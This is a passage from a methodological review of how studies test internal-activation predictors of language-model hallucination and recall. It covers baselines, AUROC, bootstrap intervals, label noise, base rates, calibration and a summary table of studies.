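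| Baseline | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, NQ-Open | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.789 | 0.700 | 0.627 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.832 | 0.742 | 0.707 | 0.729 |

An AUROC of 0.80 for a distribution measure would be unremarkable for Llama on TriviaQA but impressive for Mistral. *The Detectability Gap* reports only 0.61 for agreement among final answers on TriviaQA, which is another reason to run the baselines on the same model and questions rather than borrow them from another paper.

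*Inside-Out* (2025) recommends comparing an internal score with several measures of confidence from the output, including the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and the model's response when asked whether the answer is correct. It also recommends scoring each fact over several paraphrases.

Villuri and colleagues showed how much difference the right confidence baseline can make. They asked Qwen3 0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and it answered "YES" every time, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A probe on its internal vectors separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. This alone does not show that the model had knowledge it could not express, because the margin between its scores for "YES" and "NO" already had an AUROC of 0.887. The margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but the model always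 answered "YES" because the margin was above zero for all of them. The probe improved on the margin's AUROC by 0.076 in this model and by only 0.008 in Qwen3 8B. The task is logic, so the figures may differ for factual recall.

The visible text can itself be a strong predictor of correctness. When Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves, ten features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness better than the vectors did. Under the stricter grading, the AUROC for the 4B model was 0.947 with the text features and 0.818 with a probe. Many wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a predictor could identify them from the text. *The Illusion of Progress* also reports that answer length alone often matched more elaborate detectors.

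The hardest baseline for a measure of distribution to beat is a plain probe on the model's hidden states, because both come from the same internal activity. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Unlike KEEN, these probes use the activity after the whole question, so they can give two questions about Napoleon different scores. Probes trained on trivia predicted accuracy on several other knowledge datasets and outperformed both black-box baselines and the models' stated confidence, but they did poorly on mathematical reasoning. If adding spread or entanglement to such a probe doesn't improve its predictions, that measure isn't needed to predict errors, though it may still help explain them.

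*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* sets a good example by comparing its component-based measure with six baselines, including token entropy, agreement between samples and a plain probe.

### What an AUROC of 0.80 can hide

In a hypothetical example of these comparisons, researchers write 600 questions in four wordings each and give all 2,400 prompts to one language model. They fit a baseline predictor that uses page views, answer probability, agreement among ten samples and a plain probe, and a second predictor that adds an entanglement score. They hold out each group of questions in turn, keeping all four wordings of a question together, so that the predictions for each prompt come from predictors fitted without any wording of its question.

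The baseline has an AUROC of 0.78, and adding the entanglement score raises it to 0.80, a gain of only 0.02. A paper that reported only the 0.80 would make the score look more useful than it is. The score could even have an AUROC of 0.70 by itself and add nothing to the baseline, if it only duplicated the information in page views.

To find out how certain the gain is, the researchers use a bootstrap:

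1. Draw 600 questions at random from the original 600, allowing repeats, and take all four wordings of each question drawn.
2. Calculate both AUROCs on this sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Drawing prompts instead of questions would treat the four wordings of each question as independent. If results for any two of those wordings have a correlation of 0.6, the four count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 1.4, independent prompts. The 2,400 prompts then count as about 860, and the interval should be √2.8, or about 1.67, times as wide.

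| Test | Baseline | With the entanglement score | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same domain, resampled by prompt | 0.78 | 0.80 | +0.02 | +0.006 to +0.034 |
| Same domain, resampled by question | 0.78 | 0.80 | +0.02 | −0.003 to +0.043 |
| New domain, resampled by question | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.01 | −0.04 to +0.02 |

With the correct interval, the researchers can't rule out that the score adds nothing. On the new domain, adding the score slightly lowers AUROC, from the baseline's 0.70 to 0.69. If the table left out the baseline, 0.69 might look like respectable transfer.

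When Villuri and colleagues resampled whole logical structures in this way, the interval for their probe's advantage over the margin was 0.057 to 0.096 in the smallest model but only 0.000 to 0.019 in the 8B model.

### When the labels are wrong

All these scores assume that the researchers know which answers are wrong. Suppose a fraction *a* of the answers labelled wrong are really correct, and a fraction *b* of those labelled correct are really wrong. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the predictor's score, then

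measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − *a* − *b*)

Random label errors make a predictor look worse and shrink any added value in the same proportion. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.78.

Label errors that follow a pattern can make a detector look better than it is. Many studies have graded answers with ROUGE, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. If the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra", the ROUGE score is 0.2. The usual threshold is 0.3, so this correct answer counts as a hallucination. A detector that flags long answers will then appear to detect false answers.

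*The Illusion of Progress* compared detectors under ROUGE and under a language-model judge. For Mistral on NQ-Open, the perplexity detector's score fell from 0.852 under ROUGE to 0.584 under the judge. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, dividing the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

The judge made mistakes too. Human graders checked 200 answers chosen to include cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed. They found no error in 26% of the answers the judge had flagged as hallucinations, and in 60% of those ROUGE had flagged. These rates would probably be lower in a random sample, but they are large compared with a gain of 0.02.

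*The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, which favours any detector that responds to uncertainty. Kim and colleagues tested seven such detectors. The detectors' average score was highest, at 0.61, on errors where the model expressed uncertainty under some variation of the prompt. It was 0.54 on confabulations, which no variation corrected, and 0.43 on semantic illusions, which some variation did correct. A test that mixes these three kinds of error could give a detector credit for finding the least misleading ones.

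An answer can also be true but less specific than it could be, as when a model says that Napoleon was born in France rather than in Ajaccio. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) labels truth and specificity separately. A measure of knowledge might predict how specific an answer is without predicting whether it is false, and a single "correct" label would hide the difference.

### Base rates and calibration

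AUROC measures how well a detector ranks wrong answers above right ones, but anyone who uses the detector has to decide which answers to reject. Two tests can give the same AUROC even if the detector's warnings are correct much less often in one of them. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and falsely flags 20% of right ones. In a test with 500 wrong and 500 right answers, it flags 400 wrong and 100 right, so 80% of its warnings are correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 80 wrong and 180 right, so 31% of its warnings are correct.

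*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a fall of this kind. Its probes read one model's activity to detect unsupported statements in texts written by other models. F1, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of warnings that are justified, was 0.763 overall but about 0.40 for the two models that hallucinated in about 10% of their outputs. In the invented example, F1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.44 with no change in the detector.

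Combining groups with different error rates can also raise an AUROC. The *Grounding Probes* detector scored 0.894 on all tasks together but averaged 0.859 within individual tasks. Part of the pooled score came from distinguishing tasks that produce more hallucinations from those that produce fewer. Mixing easy and hard relations could raise the AUROC of a measure of spread in the same way, so its AUROC should also be reported for each relation.

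A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed rates, so that about 30% of the answers given a 30% risk turn out to be wrong. On its worst task, the *Grounding Probes* detector was off by an average of 12 percentage points. A detector that ranks answers well can also classify them poorly if its threshold is badly placed, as happened with some H-Neuron classifiers. Qwen3 0.6B's accuracy on the logic task rose from 50% to 81% when Villuri and colleagues changed only the threshold on its "YES" margin, using other logical structures to choose the new one.

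### Random labels and missing inputs

Researchers can check that a probe has not merely fitted chance patterns by replacing the labels with random ones, repeating the whole procedure and seeing whether the held-out AUROC falls to about 0.5. Villuri and colleagues shuffled the labels within each logical structure, so each structure kept its original numbers of valid and invalid conclusions. Shuffling across structures would also have removed any differences in difficulty between them and made the real result look more impressive.

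Random labels can also expose leakage between wordings. In the experiment with 600 questions, the researchers could toss a coin for each question and use the result to label all four wordings. If they then split the prompts at random, a probe could learn a question's label from some wordings and reproduce it on the others. If they split by question, the probe should do no better than chance.

One way to test where a predictor gets its information is to remove part of its input. On the logic task, a probe that received the conclusion without its premises still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for one that received both. Evidently, many invalid conclusions sounded wrong even without the premises. In a similar check using only text, Boer and colleagues predicted the source of an answer from word counts with an F1 of 0.65–0.68, while their best probes reached 0.96. For factual questions,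 the equivalent test would give the predictor the answer but not the question.

### Changing the measure without helping the model

Passing all these tests would show that a measure predicts errors, but not that distribution causes them. To show that, researchers have to change the distribution and see whether the errors change. Rewriting the prompt to name more entities, as Shah and colleagues did, also gives the model more clues, so any change in errors could come from the clues instead.

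Kim and colleagues checked their paraphrases for such clues. If *Q* is the original question, *V* a rewording and *A* the correct answer, they calculated

Δ*I* = log *P*(*A* | *V*) − log *P*(*A* | *Q*)

Δ*I* is zero when the rewording leaves the answer's probability unchanged. If the rewording raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, Δ*I* is log 3, or about 1.1. The values centred on zero, so the paraphrases did not generally give the answer away.

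This check needs a change before it can test distribution. If higher entanglement helps a model recall a fact, rewording the prompt to raise it will also raise the answer's probability in that model, and Δ*I* will be positive even if the prompt contains no clues. Researchers could instead calculate Δ*I* in a second model that never learned the fact. If the rewording raises the answer's probability in that model too, it must contain clues.

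Changing the model while keeping the prompt fixed is safer. Kaplan and colleagues came close to this when they taught models invented places with either name-like or random labels and asked the same questions about real cities. A similar experiment on spread would need two versions of a model that had learned the same facts equally often but spread them over different numbers of components.

### What the main studies tested

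The last column of the table separates studies that predict recall from those that predict hallucination.

| Study | Predictor | Held out | Baselines it beat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and Geva | Vectors at an entity's name | New entities | Page views; probes on attention and MLP outputs | Recall, as accuracy per entity |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Vectors after the question | New questions and knowledge datasets | Black-box baselines; stated confidence | Recall |
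| Shah and colleagues | Co-mention graph, unlearning method, model size, domain and wording | New questions; a new domain | No comparison with popularity, confidence, agreement or a plain probe | Recall |
| Cheang and colleagues | Vectors at the last token | New prompts on the same four relations | Answer probability; page views; agreement | Hallucination, in two types |
| Gao and colleagues | Activity of H-Neurons | New questions and datasets | Random neurons, with one exception | Hallucination, as any wrong answer to real questions |
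| Vaddi and Vaddi | Activity of H-Neurons | New questions; new domains | Chance, narrowly on new domains | Hallucination, as any wrong answer |
| van Dijk | Concentration of attention | New answers from the same dataset | Answer length; an earlier probe did slightly better on TriviaQA | Hallucination, as any wrong answer |
| Liang and colleagues | Distance to the nearest learned fact | Identifiers the model had not learned; the learned ones had helped to define the measure | Entropy of the prediction | Hallucination about unlearned identifiers |
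| Villuri and colleagues | Vectors at the answer or the end of the prompt | New logical structures | The model's own "YES" margin; text baselines | Neither: whether a conclusion is valid |
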